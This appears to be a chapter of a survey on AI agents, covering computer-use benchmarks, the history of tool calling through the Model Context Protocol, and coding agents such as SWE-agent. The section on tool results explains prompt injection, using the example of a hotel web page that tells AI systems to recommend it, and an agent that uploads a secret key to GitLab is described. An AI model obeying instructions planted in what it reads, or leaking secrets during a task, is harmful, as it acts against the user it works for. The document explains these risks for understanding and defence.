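Even a model that locates a button correctly may miss it if the scaffold doesn't account for changes in the screenshot's size. Anthropic's *Best practices for computer and browser use with Claude* warns that the company's service shrinks large screenshots before the model receives them. For the Claude 4.6 models, the limit was 1,568 pixels on the longer side and 1.15 million pixels in total. If a screenshot is shrunk to half its width and height, a button 1,200 pixels from the left edge of the screen appears 600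 pixels from the left edge of the image. Unless the scaffold converts the coordinates back, the click will land 600 pixels too far to the left. Anthropic advises developers to shrink the screenshots themselves so that they know which scale applies.

OpenAI's results from January 2025 give a rough idea of how much performance agents lost by working through the screen. On WebArena, a set of tasks on imitation shops, forums and other sites, the best earlier system that used the screen, mouse and keyboard had scored 36.2%, while the best agent built specifically for the web had scored 57.1%. OpenAI's model reached 58.1% through the screen. The two earlier systems also differed in other ways, so the 21-point gap between them can't be attributed to perception alone. Still, someone with a good web agent in 2024 could not expect it to work as well after simply switching it to screenshots.

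Computer use also meant adapting the model to the software rather than the software to the model. Nakano and colleagues built separate browsers for people and for the model. Anthropic's model uses the interfaces made for people, which the company describes as making "the model fit the tools". Any program with buttons and menus for human users is now also a tool for agents, whether or not its developer intended that.

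### Short tasks and long ones

OSWorld, the best-known test of computer use, contains 369 tasks on ordinary desktop software, such as editing a document or downloading a set of files. People score about 72%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 14.9% in October 2024, and OpenAI's model scored 38.1% three months later. By June 2026, according to The Decoder's *Google bakes computer control directly into Gemini 3.5 Flash*, Claude Opus 4.8 had reached 83.4% and Gemini 3.5 Flash 78.4%, both above the human score. Google had previously offered computer use only in a separate model, but Gemini 3.5 Flash is a general one.

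These scores measure agents working without supervision. One example prompt that OpenAI published gives the model full authority to act and includes an instruction not to ask for confirmation. A person shopping with Operator would have faced interruptions that the benchmark leaves out.

OSWorld's tasks are also short, typically taking a person about two minutes and an agent about 30 steps. *OSWorld 2.0* (Yuan et al., 2026), published in June, replaced them with 108 tasks that take a skilled person a median of 1.6 hours. In one, the agent has to file an expense claim. It reads the company's guidelines, matches receipts in an inbox to charges in a bank account, and finds the employee's details in an old report. While it works, a new email arrives that changes what it should claim. The evidence also contains an inconsistency that only the user can resolve, so the agent has to notice it and ask.

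Tasks have about 27 checkpoints on average, and the benchmark reports two scores. Full completion, also called binary accuracy, is the share of tasks in which the agent passed every checkpoint. The partial score is the average share of checkpoints passed, with some counting for more than others. Claude Opus 4.8, the best agent in the original tests, had a partial score of 54.8% but fully completed only 20.6% of tasks.

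An agent that passes most checkpoints can still fail most long tasks. If it had a 95% chance of passing each of 27 checkpoints, and the results were independent, it would complete only a quarter of its tasks. With a 54.8% chance at each one, it would complete practically none. Opus 4.8 completed a fifth, so the checkpoints it passed must have been concentrated in certain tasks.

Two agents with similar partial scores can therefore differ in how many tasks they finish. GPT-5.5 had a partial score of 49.5% and completed 13.0% of the tasks, while Claude Opus 4.7 had a partial score of 48.9% and completed 18.2%. The full-completion rate is usually more relevant to someone who needs an expense claim filed. A partly completed claim may save some time, but a person still has to check which parts are correct.

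Later models have improved on both measures. The table gives results collected by Steel.dev's *OSWorld 2*, a public tracker, as of late November 2026.

| System | Full completion | Partial score | Who ran the test, and how |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 41.7% | 77.9% | Anthropic, with modified tasks and grading |
| Simular Sai | 28.3% | 73.0% | Simular AI, a co-author of the benchmark |
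| GPT-6 Astra | not given | 72.6% | OpenAI, on the tasks that work offline |
| Gemini 4 Argon | not given | 69.2% | Google, on the tasks that work offline; best of three runs |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31.4% | 68.3% | Snorkel AI, a co-author of the benchmark |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 32.0% | 66.9% | Meta |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27.3% | 62.7% | Snorkel AI |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6% | 54.8% | The benchmark's creators |

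The rows are not strictly comparable because the creators revised some tasks and grading in August, and Anthropic's changes make Fable 5.1's result particularly hard to compare. Without that result, the highest full-completion score rose from 20.6% in June to 32.0% a few months later, though the agent still failed to finish about two-thirds of the tasks.

Speed has improved as well. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model took roughly 40 minutes per task in a simulation, compared with 75 for GPT-5.6 Sol. It also reports that Astra scored 92.7% on ScreenSpot-Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 76.9%. ScreenSpot-Pro tests whether a model can locate items in screenshots of professional software.

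The newest models do not yet appear in the tracker. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) gives OpenAI's results for GPT-6.2 Astra, released on 17 November, on a different test, Agents' Last Exam. OpenAI put it 5.5 points ahead of Claude Fable 5.2 in partial credit, but the two scores covered different numbers of tasks. The test is also a weaker measure of screen control, because only 34% of its public tasks named graphical software as the main tool, according to Yuan and colleagues.

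### Why agents leave long tasks unfinished

Yuan and colleagues concluded that poor clicking was no longer the main obstacle. Agents forgot requirements from the instructions, overlooked messages that arrived partway through, guessed when they should have asked the user, and submitted work without checking it. Every model spent less than 7% of its effort on recovering from or repairing its own mistakes. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 completed 20% to 24% of tasks that would take a person less than 45 minutes, and none that would take more than 163 minutes.

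*OSWorld-Pro* (Dong, 2026) divided more than 300 tasks into over 2,800 subgoals to find out where agents go wrong. Click errors were still among the main problems, along with actions unrelated to the current subgoal. Claude Opus 5 scored 75.7% on this test, compared with 83.4% on OSWorld.

Text commands remain useful even when an agent can control the screen. In OSWorld 2.0, GPT-5.5 spent 78% of its effort on code, files and direct requests to programs. Claude Opus 4.7 spent roughly 37% on these and roughly 37% on the graphical interface. Working through files is often faster, but an agent that does so may miss a requirement that appears only on the screen. Some developers now give agents both text commands and screen control from the start. For example, *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) describes an agent that can click and type on a desktop and run shell commands on the same machine.

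Phone agents also do better on short tasks than on long ones. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) describes specialised agents as having saturated the simpler, single-app tasks in AndroidWorld, a test of phone control. But Ellis (2026), in *OS-Omni Benchmarks AI Agents on Cross-Platform Long-Horizon Tasks*, reports that agents fell well short of human performance in a new test of long tasks on phones, desktops and the web.

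Long tasks also give an agent more chances to cause harm that a completion score doesn't measure. Yuan and colleagues describe an agent that is asked to upload a software project to GitLab, a site for sharing code, and uploads a file containing a secret key along with the rest. Deleting the file afterwards would not help if someone had already copied the key.

Anthropic's *Computer use tool*, a guide for developers, recommends asking a person to confirm payments, agreements to terms of service and other actions with real consequences. It also warns that the model may follow instructions hidden in a web page, even when they conflict with what the user asked for. Confirmation works well for a payment because the amount and the recipient fit in one short message. Before the GitLab upload, the user would have said yes to a message that asked only whether to upload the project, because they had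 requested it. To prevent the leak, the agent would have had to notice the key and mention it.

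## Tool calling: from chatbot plugins to a common agent interface

Models search documents, browse the web and control screens through tool calls, in which the model names a function and other software runs it. Many people first saw this interface in 2023, when OpenAI connected ChatGPT to services such as Expedia. Agents now use nearly the same format, but developers had to do much more work on the connections around it so that these could serve many applications at once and track jobs that last for hours.

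### One call in full

In the flight search from earlier, the developer starts by describing the function in JSON, a text format for structured data:

```
{"name": "search_flights",
 "description": "Find flights on a given date, cheapest first.",
 "parameters": {
   "type": "object",
   "properties": {
     "from": {"type": "string", "description": "Airport code"},
     "to":   {"type": "string", "description": "Airport code"},
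     "date": {"type": "string", "description": "Year-month-day"}},
   "required": ["from", "to", "date"]}}
```

The scaffold puts this description into the context along with the traveller's request. It also needs a way to distinguish a call from ordinary text. *Scaling Agentic Capabilities, Not Context* (2026), a paper on training models to handle large numbers of tools, includes a prompt that does this. It instructs the model to write each call as a JSON object between an opening and a closing marker. For the flight to Lisbon, the model would write this between the markers:

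```
{"name": "search_flights",
 "arguments": {"from": "BOS", "to": "LIS", "date": "2027-03-12"}}
```

The model's part ends there. The scaffold finds the markers, reads the text between them and runs code that the developer wrote:

```
call = read_json(output)
if call.name == "search_flights":
    result = fare_database.find(call.arguments)
```

The database returns its own piece of JSON, which the scaffold adds to the context before it calls the model again:

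```
{"flights": [{"id": "F7", "departs": "18:40", "price": 412},
             {"id": "F2", "departs": "21:15", "price": 455}]}
```

The model has only written a request, so the scaffold decides what happens next. If the model leaves out the date, the scaffold can return an error and let it try again. But the JSON doesn't include a reason for the request, so the scaffold has little basis for telling whether a call follows from the traveller's wishes or from a misunderstanding.

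### ChatGPT plugins

OpenAI's March 2023 announcement, *ChatGPT plugins*, lists twelve outside companies as the first partners, including Expedia, OpenTable and Instacart. To create a plugin, a company published a description of its functions and a short manifest file, which contained one description of the service for people and another for the model. Users chose their plugins at the start of a conversation, and ChatGPT's software put the documentation for those plugins in the model's context.

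Programmers found this easy to work with. In *I built a ChatGPT plugin to answer questions about data*, Willison (2023) describes connecting his own database software to ChatGPT the day after the announcement.

*How AI agents got good at using tools* (Lee, 2025) reports that the public made little use of plugins. OpenAI replaced them that autumn with GPTs, custom chatbots that could also contact outside services, but these did not catch on with consumers either. One possible reason is that plugins saved people little work. A traveller could already search for flights on Expedia's website, and to see the same flights in a chat window, she first had to switch on the right plugin.

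OpenAI expected open standards to emerge for connecting applications to AI, and described its plugin format as an early attempt at one. Anthropic introduced such a standard a year and a half later.

### Function calling

In June 2023, OpenAI gave developers a similar mechanism for their own software. Its *Function calling and other API updates* (2023) introduced versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 that were fine-tuned, or trained further, to detect when a request needed a function and to write JSON that matched the function's description. A model that lacked these skills might look up the weather when a user only says hello, or leave out a bracket and break the program that reads its output.

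Most of OpenAI's examples would suit an assistant. In one, the model turns a question about how many orders a company placed last month into a database query. In another, it passes the names of everyone mentioned in a Wikipedia article to a function, which need not do anything because the developer only wants the names in a fixed format. But one example involves an action, with the model turning a request to invite a friend for coffee into a call to `send_email`.

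Willison (2023) wrote on the day of the release that function calling was in effect the ReAct pattern, with models fine-tuned to carry it out. ReAct relied on examples in the prompt, whereas OpenAI had trained the behaviour into the model's weights, so function calling combined an interface with a trained skill.

### How Toolformer learned when to call a tool

OpenAI did not explain in its announcement how it created its training examples. A few months earlier, researchers at Meta had published a method that needed almost no human labelling. In *Toolformer*, Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues (2023) trained GPT-J, an open model with 6.7 billion parameters, to use a calculator, a calendar, a Wikipedia search engine, a translation system and a separate question-answering model.

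Toolformer started with ordinary web text. For each tool, it gave GPT-J a few human-written examples and had the model insert calls wherever they might help. Software then ran every call and recorded the result. Most of these calls were useless, so Toolformer kept a call only if its result made the following text easier for the model to predict.

One of their examples is the sentence "Out of 1400 participants, 400 (or 29%) passed the test." Before "29%", the model might insert `Calculator(400 / 1400)`, which returns 0.29. The researchers measured how hard the rest of the sentence was to predict with a weighted loss:

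```
L = - Σ w(t) × log p(t)
```

Here t numbers the tokens after the call, starting from 0, and p(t) is the probability the model gives to the token that actually appears at position t. The weight w(t) is 1/3 for the first token and falls in equal steps to 1/15 for the fifth. Later tokens have no weight, so a call has to help the model predict the tokens right after it.

The software computed this loss with the call and its result in front of the text, with the call alone, and with neither. It kept the call if the loss with the result was lower than both of the others by at least a set threshold. The test with the call alone was necessary because a call can itself hint at the text that follows, as `400 / 1400` suggests that a percentage is coming.

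Suppose the model gives "29" a probability of 0.02 with no call, 0.03 with the call alone and 0.9 with the result. The negative logarithms are 3.91, 3.51 and 0.11. If the later tokens are equally easy to predict in each case, the result lowers the loss by (3.51 - 0.11) / 3, or about 1.13, so the call would pass a threshold of 1.0. At that threshold, one of those the researchers reported, the filter left 60,974 examples with Wikipedia searches but only 994 with the calculator.

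Schick and colleagues then trained GPT-J on the text containing the remaining calls. When the trained model writes a call, software pauses generation, runs the tool, inserts the result and lets the model continue.

Toolformer beat the best model of its own size by 5.2 to 18.6 points on three sets of statements with a missing fact to fill in. It also beat GPT-3, which was about 25 times larger. In 98.1% of cases it called the question-answering tool, which was itself a language model with access to retrieved documents. Much of the improvement therefore came from choosing the right tool, and it would have been smaller with a worse one.

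The trained model also tended to underuse its tools, so the researchers let it start a call whenever the token that begins one was among its ten most likely next tokens. They also limited it to one call per input to keep it from making calls endlessly. As a result, it could not search, read the results and search again, as an agent does.

The filter's design also prevents it from identifying useful actions. It can identify a useful calculation because the answer appears in the text, but the words after "I emailed Anna" are no easier to predict if software really sends the email. Training a model to act requires a different signal, such as whether the model completed the task, and later training methods provide one.

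### Agent frameworks

Before function calling, developers had to extract a model's tool requests from ordinary text. LangChain, an open-source framework released in October 2022, provided ready-made code for this. Its early agents followed the ReAct layout. The framework prompted the model to write a line beginning with "Action:" and another beginning with "Action Input:", then searched the output for those labels. If the model left out a line or added a remark, the search could fail and the run could stop.

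After June 2023, LangChain added agents that used OpenAI's function calls instead. As other companies released their own versions, LangChain added a common interface, so a developer could describe `search_flights` once and try it with several models. AutoGen, whose applications Cihon and colleagues rated for autonomy, also added support for function calls. The frameworks' developers could then rely on the model's training for the format of requests and concentrate on the loop around the model.

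Each framework still had its own way of packaging tools. A flight search tool written for LangChain did not work in ChatGPT or a code editor unless someone connected it separately.

### The Model Context Protocol

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard that lets AI applications find and use external tools and data sources. Latent Space's *The Creators of Model Context Protocol* (2025), an interview with the Anthropic engineers David Soria Parra and Justin Spahr-Summers, traces it to July 2024. Soria Parra was tired of copying text back and forth between Claude Desktop, Anthropic's chat application, and his code editor. He could have connected those two programs, but every other pair would have needed the same work.

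If every application needs its own connector to every service, N applications and M services require N × M connectors. With a shared protocol, each application and each service implements the protocol once, for a total of N + M implementations. Ten applications and fifty services would therefore need 60 implementations instead of 500 connectors. Soria Parra and Spahr-Summers took the idea from the Language Server Protocol, which had solved the same problem for code editors and programming languages.

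The saving depends on everyone choosing the same protocol. Anthropic released MCP in November 2024, and Lee reports that OpenAI adopted it the following March and Google in April. Anthropic later donated it to the Linux Foundation, which houses the Agentic AI Foundation.

*Architecture* (2026), part of the Model Context Protocol specification, describes how hosts, clients and servers connect. A host is the application that runs the model, such as a chat program or an agent's scaffold. A server is a program that provides access to something, such as a calendar or a database, and it can run on the same computer or elsewhere on the internet. The host creates a separate client to handle the connection to each server.

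In the flight example, the server sends the host a description of `search_flights` much like the one above, and the host shows it to the model. When the model writes its call, the client sends the server a request. Without some technical fields, it looks like this:

```
{"method": "tools/call",
 "params": {"name": "search_flights",
            "arguments": {"from": "BOS", "to": "LIS", "date": "2027-03-12"}}}
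```

The request to an MCP server contains the tool name and arguments that the model wrote. MCP therefore didn't change the model's side of the interface, and a model trained to call functions in a chatbot could use MCP servers through any host. The server doesn't receive the rest of the conversation and has no access to what other servers are doing.

Anthropic's launch announcement, *Model Context Protocol*, describes MCP as a standard for connecting "AI assistants" to data. Agents were also considered from the start. According to AI Engineer, Theodora Chu recalled that the creators also wanted models to take actions in the systems they could reach.

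The original design gave users and applications a larger role than they have in most current uses. A server could offer prompts, which a user inserts; resources, such as documents, which the application selects; and tools, which the model chooses to call. The first implementation used a prompt, and Soria Parra gives the example of a user pulling a crash report into the conversation before the model starts work. By April 2025, the creators guessed that tools made up 95% or more of integrations. They had also imagined applications building a search index from a server's documents, as in RAG, but knew of nobody who had done it.

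Connecting tools became so easy that applications could end up with too many. ShiftMag's *MCP Co-Creator Explains Why MCP Needs More Than the Protocol to Scale* reports Soria Parra's warning that tool descriptions alone can take up more than 20% of the context window. Models also choose less reliably when many tools overlap. He recommends loading descriptions only when the model needs them. The prompt in *Scaling Agentic Capabilities, Not Context* does this by including a tool that fetches the descriptions of other tools.

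### From one desktop to many servers

Jaiswal (2026), in *MCP 2026-07-28*, an article published by the Agentic AI Foundation, explains that MCP's designers had in mind a single application, such as Claude Desktop, that would start a server program on the same computer and keep a connection open to it. The two programs first exchanged messages about which version and features they supported, and both stored this information until the connection closed.

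This works badly for a popular online service, which runs many copies of its server and sends each request to whichever is free. If one copy stores the opening exchange, later requests must go back to that copy, or all the copies must share their records. In an interview with the MLOps Community, Soria Parra said the designers had kept this memory because they believed agents were "somewhat stateful". The problems became clear when very large companies ran thousands of servers to handle millions of requests.

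The version released on 28 July 2026 is stateless, meaning the protocol no longer relies on the server to store information from earlier requests. Each request now carries the protocol version, the application's identity and the features it supports, so any copy of the server can answer it.

Some tasks still need information to persist between calls, and the server can now return an identifier for the model to include in later calls. In Jaiswal's example, a call that starts a purchase returns the identifier `bsk_8f3a` for the shopping basket. The model includes that identifier when it adds an address and again when it confirms the order. The Model Context Protocol (2026) project prefers this to the old arrangement because the model can see the identifier and pass it to other tools. However, this adds a new risk because Codex and other agents shorten their context during long runs. An agent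 whose summary left out `bsk_8f3a` would have to look it up again to finish the purchase.

The previous version also handled long operations poorly. Jaiswal writes that an application had to wait for a tool to finish, and the connection could time out if this took several minutes. With an optional extension called Tasks, the server can return a task number at once and the application can check on the job later, even after losing its connection. Chatbot users waiting for an answer seldom need this, but an agent needs it for work such as a lengthy data transfer.

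A server can also reply that it needs more information, and the application then repeats the call with the answer. Soria Parra explains in Stack Overflow's *No need for Ctrl+C when you have MCP* (2026) that the designers added this feature so that a server could require an answer from the user and not from the model. Supabase, a database company, plans to use it to ask for confirmation before running a query that would delete data, though this safeguard only works if a user is there to answer.

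### How much people and agents use MCP

The Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP Usage Surged as the Protocol Went Stateless* (2026) reports that MCP calls from ChatGPT users reached 98 times their January level by August 2026, and more than doubled in August alone. The foundation exists partly to promote MCP. It does not give the number of calls, so the January level may have been very low. OpenAI was expanding ChatGPT's support for MCP during this period.

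The number of calls can grow much faster than the number of users or tasks. In the foundation's example, ChatGPT might respond to a request to prepare for a meeting by checking a calendar and then searching Slack, email and Google Drive. If it used to check only the calendar, the same request now produces four calls instead of one. The figure also comes from a product best known as an assistant, so it can't show that agents account for the growth.

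Download counts are larger but harder to interpret. The MCP project reported close to half a billion monthly downloads of its main developer kits in July 2026. On the same day, Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reported more than 400 million a month, four times as many as at the start of the year. Automated systems often download the same package each time they start, so neither number measures how many people or agents use MCP.

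The MCP project's release post includes a more direct comparison. In it, Austin Parker of Honeycomb, which makes software for monitoring computer systems, said that agents made nearly 20% of the company's interactive queries each month. That is a large share for such a new kind of user, but people still made about four-fifths of the queries.

### Tools that read and tools that act

A flight search gives a model information, while a booking tool lets it change something. In *How are AI agents used?*, Stein (2026), of the UK AI Security Institute, applied this distinction to 177,436 public MCP tools, using a language model to sort them into three categories. People who checked samples agreed with the model's choice of category 81% of the time.

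| Category | Example | Share of published tools | Share of downloads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | Searching for event tickets | 50.6% | 31.7% |
| Reasoning | Working through a biomedical question | 13.4% | 3.3% |
| Action | Sending cryptocurrency | 36.0% | 64.8% |

From November 2024 to February 2026, action tools' monthly share of downloads rose from 27% to 65%, mainly because developers downloaded more tools for controlling browsers and whole computers. The number of servers that can make payments rose from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026.

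These figures measure installations, not calls. Stein had download data for only 3,854 of the 19,388 servers, and counted each download of a server as one use of every tool on it. Suppose 100 people install a server with two tools for reading documents, and another 100 install one with 18 tools for controlling a browser. This method records 200 uses of perception tools and 1,800 of action tools, so action tools account for 90% of use even though the two servers are equally popular. Browser-control servers tend to split clicking, typing and scrolling into separate tools, so the method may exaggerate the shift towards action.

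The sample also leans towards programmers. It includes servers installed for coding agents but leaves out the ready-made connectors that people switch on in Claude or ChatGPT. The trend is therefore better evidence of which tools developers are trying out in agents than of how most people use AI.

*Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026) sorted a different set of tools by function. Operating an online platform was the largest group at 44.4%, followed by content processing at 22.4% and web access at 14.8%. Running commands in a terminal made up 5.0%. Operating a platform can mean either reading from it or changing it, so these groups don't confirm or contradict Stein's split. The study also found security-sensitive functions in many kinds of server, which makes risky servers hard to identify by subject.

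Although the interface came from assistants, individual tools could reach developers first, as Google Calendar did in Stein's data. Someone published an unofficial MCP server for it in December 2024. Anthropic added a ready-made calendar connection to Claude in April 2025, and OpenAI added one to ChatGPT in August.

### When a tool's result contains an instruction

A tool's result enters the context as text, alongside the user's request. If a hotel's web page includes an instruction for AI systems to recommend that hotel, the model may follow it as though the user had written it. This is called prompt injection. Before the March 2023 launch of plugins, OpenAI's testers found that plugins could expose a model to it. In its June post on function calling, OpenAI warned developers that untrusted text from a tool could lead a model to take unintended actions, as a demonstration had shown.

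If an assistant recommends the hotel, the traveller may notice that it is far from the centre and choose another. An agent that can make bookings may reserve the room and plan the airport transfer and dinner around it before anyone has read the hotel's page.

Soria Parra told Stack Overflow that this problem comes from language models themselves, because a prompt does not separate trustworthy text from the rest. He added that MCP amplifies it by connecting models to more outside sources. Keeping servers apart offers limited protection, since the model can copy text from one server's result into a call to another. MCP's working groups have considered a rule that a server providing health records must be the only one connected. This would keep the records from leaking to another server, but it would also prevent an agent from comparing a patient's appointments with her calendar.

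In 2023, OpenAI advised developers to take information only from trusted tools, and to ask the user before sending an email, posting online or making a purchase. Using only trusted tools would exclude much of the web. Requiring approval makes the agent less autonomous, though a developer can limit it to a few important actions. Even then, as with the GitLab upload, the request for approval may leave out what the user needs to know, which here is the web page that led the agent to choose the hotel.

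## Code execution: from data analysis to coding agents

A tool such as `search_flights` does one job, which a programmer chose in advance. A code interpreter runs whatever program the model writes, so it can total a year of fares, draw a chart or rename a thousand files. Lambert calls it the most general tool. ChatGPT users got a code interpreter in 2023, mostly for working with data, and coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex now use code execution to change whole software projects. These agents kept the cycle of writing code, running it and reading the errors almost unchanged. Developers had more work to do on which commands the model could use, how to test whether it had succeeded and how to isolate the machine.

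### How Code Interpreter worked

OpenAI announced Code Interpreter in March 2023 alongside the ChatGPT browser. Datanami's *OpenAI Releases ChatGPT Code Interpreter, ‘Your Personal Data Analyst’* (2023) reports that paying subscribers got a beta version that July.

Suppose a user uploads a file of travel expenses and asks for the total for each month. The model writes a short program in the language Python:

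```
expenses = pandas.read_csv("expenses.csv")
expenses.groupby("month")["amount"].sum()
```

The file has dates but no column called "month", so the program stops with the message `KeyError: 'month'`. The scaffold adds this message to the context, and the model tries again:

```
expenses["month"] = expenses["date"].str[:7]
expenses.groupby("month")["amount"].sum()
```

This version takes the year and month from the first seven characters of each date and returns the totals. It doesn't have to load the file again, because OpenAI kept each session running throughout the conversation, up to a time limit. The user could also download any files the code produced. Latent Space lists an upload limit of 100 MB and more than 330 preinstalled libraries, collections of ready-made code for jobs such as drawing charts.

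The code ran in a sandbox, a computing environment with limited access to anything outside it. OpenAI blocked internet access and capped each session's resources. It acknowledged that these limits made the tool less useful, but considered them the right initial trade-off.

In *Running Python micro-benchmarks using the ChatGPT Code Interpreter alpha*, Willison (2023) describes asking ChatGPT to time two ways of detecting a change in a database. Its first program stopped with an error because it tried to create a table that already existed. Without further input from him, the model explained the mistake, rewrote the program and ran it again. He had his answer and a chart in under five minutes.

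This was already an agent loop, and nobody approved the second attempt. But the loop was short, and Willison could check its result before using it.

Error messages helped with only part of that check. After publishing his post, Willison realised that the program had started its timer before creating the tables, so the times included work he hadn't meant to measure. The code had run without an error message, and he had missed the mistake when he read it through. A program that adds euros to dollars in a file of expenses will also finish without an error message.

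### Code as the general form of action

A model can also use code to call other tools. Suppose a traveller wants the cheapest flight from Boston to Lisbon on any day in March. With the JSON format described earlier, the model would need 31 calls to `search_flights`, and all 31 lists of flights would enter the context. If the tool is available as a Python function, one program is enough:

```
best = None
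for day in range(1, 32):
    flights = search_flights("BOS", "LIS", f"2027-03-{day:02}")
    if flights and (best is None or flights[0].price < best.price):
        best = flights[0]
print(best)
```

Only the last line produces output, so the context grows by a single flight.

In *Executable Code Actions Elicit Better LLM Agents*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024) proposed that agents write every action as code, an approach they named CodeAct. They tested 17 models on 82 tasks, such as planning a trip, that usually required several tools. The models wrote their actions as Python, JSON or text in a fixed format, and had up to ten turns to reach the right answer.

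The best model, a version of GPT-4 from November 2023, solved 74.4% of the 82 tasks with code, 53.7% with text and 52.4% with JSON. It also needed about two fewer turns per task with code. Code was the best format, or tied for best, for 12 of the 17 models. But a model has to program fairly well before it benefits. Most of the open models solved almost nothing in any format, and Anthropic's small claude-instant-1 did better with JSON (31.7%) than with code (20.7%).

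Wang and colleagues attribute part of code's advantage to training data, which contains far more ordinary code than tool calls in JSON. In a separate test of single calls, where loops offer no benefit, JSON was consistently the weakest format for open models but did reasonably well with commercial ones. The researchers suspect that the companies had trained those models to use JSON, as OpenAI had said it did for function calling.

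They also trained two small open models on about 7,000 recorded runs, favouring those in which a model made an error and then corrected it. The version based on Mistral 7B solved 12.2% of the 82 tasks, whereas Mistral's own chat version had solved none. The version based on Llama 2 still solved none. Developers can therefore try to teach models to recover from errors, as the model in Willison's session seemed to do spontaneously, but the results are uneven.

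Code makes an agent's actions harder to supervise. When an agent calls `book_flight` directly, the scaffold can easily recognize the name and pause for approval. But if the loop above booked flights as well as finding them, a single action could make 31 purchases. The developer would have to put the approval step inside the booking function or restrict what any program in the sandbox can reach.

### From a notebook to a repository

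Willison defines coding agents in *257 posts tagged “coding-agents”* as systems in which a model writes code and tools then run or test it in a loop. He also applies the tag to his 2023 posts on Code Interpreter. By 2025 he described agents that run in a terminal as a standard pattern, with examples including Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex CLI and Google's Gemini CLI.

These agents use a shell instead of a Python notebook. A shell runs typed commands, so the agents can start almost any program on the machine. They also work with a repository, which holds all the files of a software project, rather than one uploaded file, so they have to find the relevant lines before they can change them.

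They also need better evidence of success than a program that runs without an error. Software projects usually include tests, small programs that compare what the code does with what it should do. A test might check that a refund of $40 reduces the day's total by $40. An agent can run the tests after each change and use the failures to decide what to try next. If no test covers the problem, the agent can write one.

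SWE-agent, a research system from Princeton, often worked this way. It typically began by writing a short script to reproduce the reported bug or by searching for the code that caused it. From the fifth turn on, its most common actions were editing a file and running Python. Its successful runs took a median of 12 steps.

The files also serve as working memory. SWE-agent's scaffold keeps the last five results in the context and reduces each older one to a single line. The model loses the text of a file it opened ten steps ago, but it can reopen the file from disk with any edits intact. People had tried something similar with Code Interpreter, and the podcast episode *Code Interpreter == GPT 4.5* includes a segment on having it write its own memory to disk. A file keeps exact wording that a summary would lose, but this only helps if the agent opens the file again.

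Code Interpreter worked on uploaded copies of files, so the originals were safe. Claude Code and Codex can work directly on a user's computer, where a mistaken command may delete something the user needs. This risk is one reason Lambert counts permissions among the scaffold's main jobs, along with managing the context and running several agents in parallel.

### A shell for people and an interface for models

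In *SWE-agent*, Yang, Jimenez and colleagues (2024) asked whether a model would do better with commands designed for it than with the shell, which programmers designed for themselves. They argued that people can skim past irrelevant output, while a model has to process every line, and the extra text can distract it.

They built what they called an agent-computer interface on top of the shell:

- Search commands return at most 50 results. If there are more, the software withholds them all and suggests a narrower search.
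- A file viewer shows 100 numbered lines at a time and states how many lines lie above and below.
- An edit command replaces a range of lines, then displays the new version. A syntax checker rejects edits that would break the program, and shows the model the error.

The researchers tested it on SWE-bench, a set of 2,294 real faults from 12 open-source Python projects. They used SWE-bench Lite, a subset of 300, for the detailed comparisons. All tests used GPT-4 Turbo.

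| What the model had | Share of the 300 tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Retrieved files and one attempt, with no commands | 2.7% |
| Plain shell, without a worked example in the prompt | 7.3% |
| Plain shell, with a worked example | 11.0% |
| SWE-agent, without a worked example | 16.3% |
| SWE-agent, with a worked example | 18.0% |
| SWE-agent without its edit command | 10.3% |
| SWE-agent without the syntax checker | 15.0% |
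| SWE-agent without its search commands | 15.7% |
| SWE-agent with search results shown one at a time | 12.0% |
| SWE-agent showing whole files | 12.7% |
| SWE-agent showing 30 lines at a time | 14.3% |
| SWE-agent with every past result left in the context | 15.0% |

With a worked example in both prompts, SWE-agent's new interface solved 54 of 300 tasks and the shell solved 33, a difference of 7 percentage points. Without the example in either prompt, the difference was 9 points. Yang and colleagues also report a gap of 10.7 points, but that comparison is unfair because only SWE-agent had the example. Some of the smaller differences in the table could be due to chance, since 2.3 points is only seven tasks.

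The result for search is the most relevant to transfer, because a design that worked well for people made the agent worse. The design showed matches one at a time, with commands for next and previous, like the search in editors such as VS Code. A person looks at a few matches and stops, but the model tended to go through every one, using up its budget or its context. It solved fewer tasks this way than with no special search commands.

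The syntax checker also came from editors built for people, where it underlines mistakes. Yang and colleagues made it block bad edits instead. Even so, just over half of all runs on the full benchmark included at least one failed edit. An attempt to edit had a 90.5% chance of eventually succeeding, but this fell to 57.2% after one failure.

The same team later built mini-SWE-agent, whose only tool is a shell. Its page on PyPI, the Python package index, describes it as "radically simpler" than their earlier system. According to *Mini-SWE-agent scores up to 74% on SWE-bench*, it has about 100 lines of Python. SWE-bench's maintainers use it to compare models on equal terms, without tuning it for higher scores.

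The 74% can't be compared directly with the 18%, because the leaderboard tested much newer models on a different selection of tasks. But it shows that a capable model can do well through an interface made for people. Training is a likely reason, since developers now train models for long stretches in shells. The special commands probably made up for weaknesses that were less severe in later models. The setup around the model still matters. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* records a significant rise in scores after a February 2026 upgrade to its scaffold, test environments and token limits, though the upgrade changed all three at once.

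### What happened to SWE-bench

Each SWE-bench task gives the model a problem report and the repository as it stood before a developer fixed the fault. The model doesn't see the tests used to grade its work. Some tests fail on the old code and should pass after a correct fix, and others check that the change hasn't broken anything else. In 2024, OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of the tasks and published the 500 best as SWE-bench Verified, which became a standard measure for new models.

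OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified in February 2026. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently. At least 59.4% of them had serious flaws, mostly in the tests. In one task, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the problem report never mentions, so a correct fix that uses another name fails. Other tests check for features that the problem reports don't mention. Because the audit covered only tasks that o3 had trouble solving, the rate across all 500 tasks was probably lower, but the flawed tasks it found make up about 16% of the full set.

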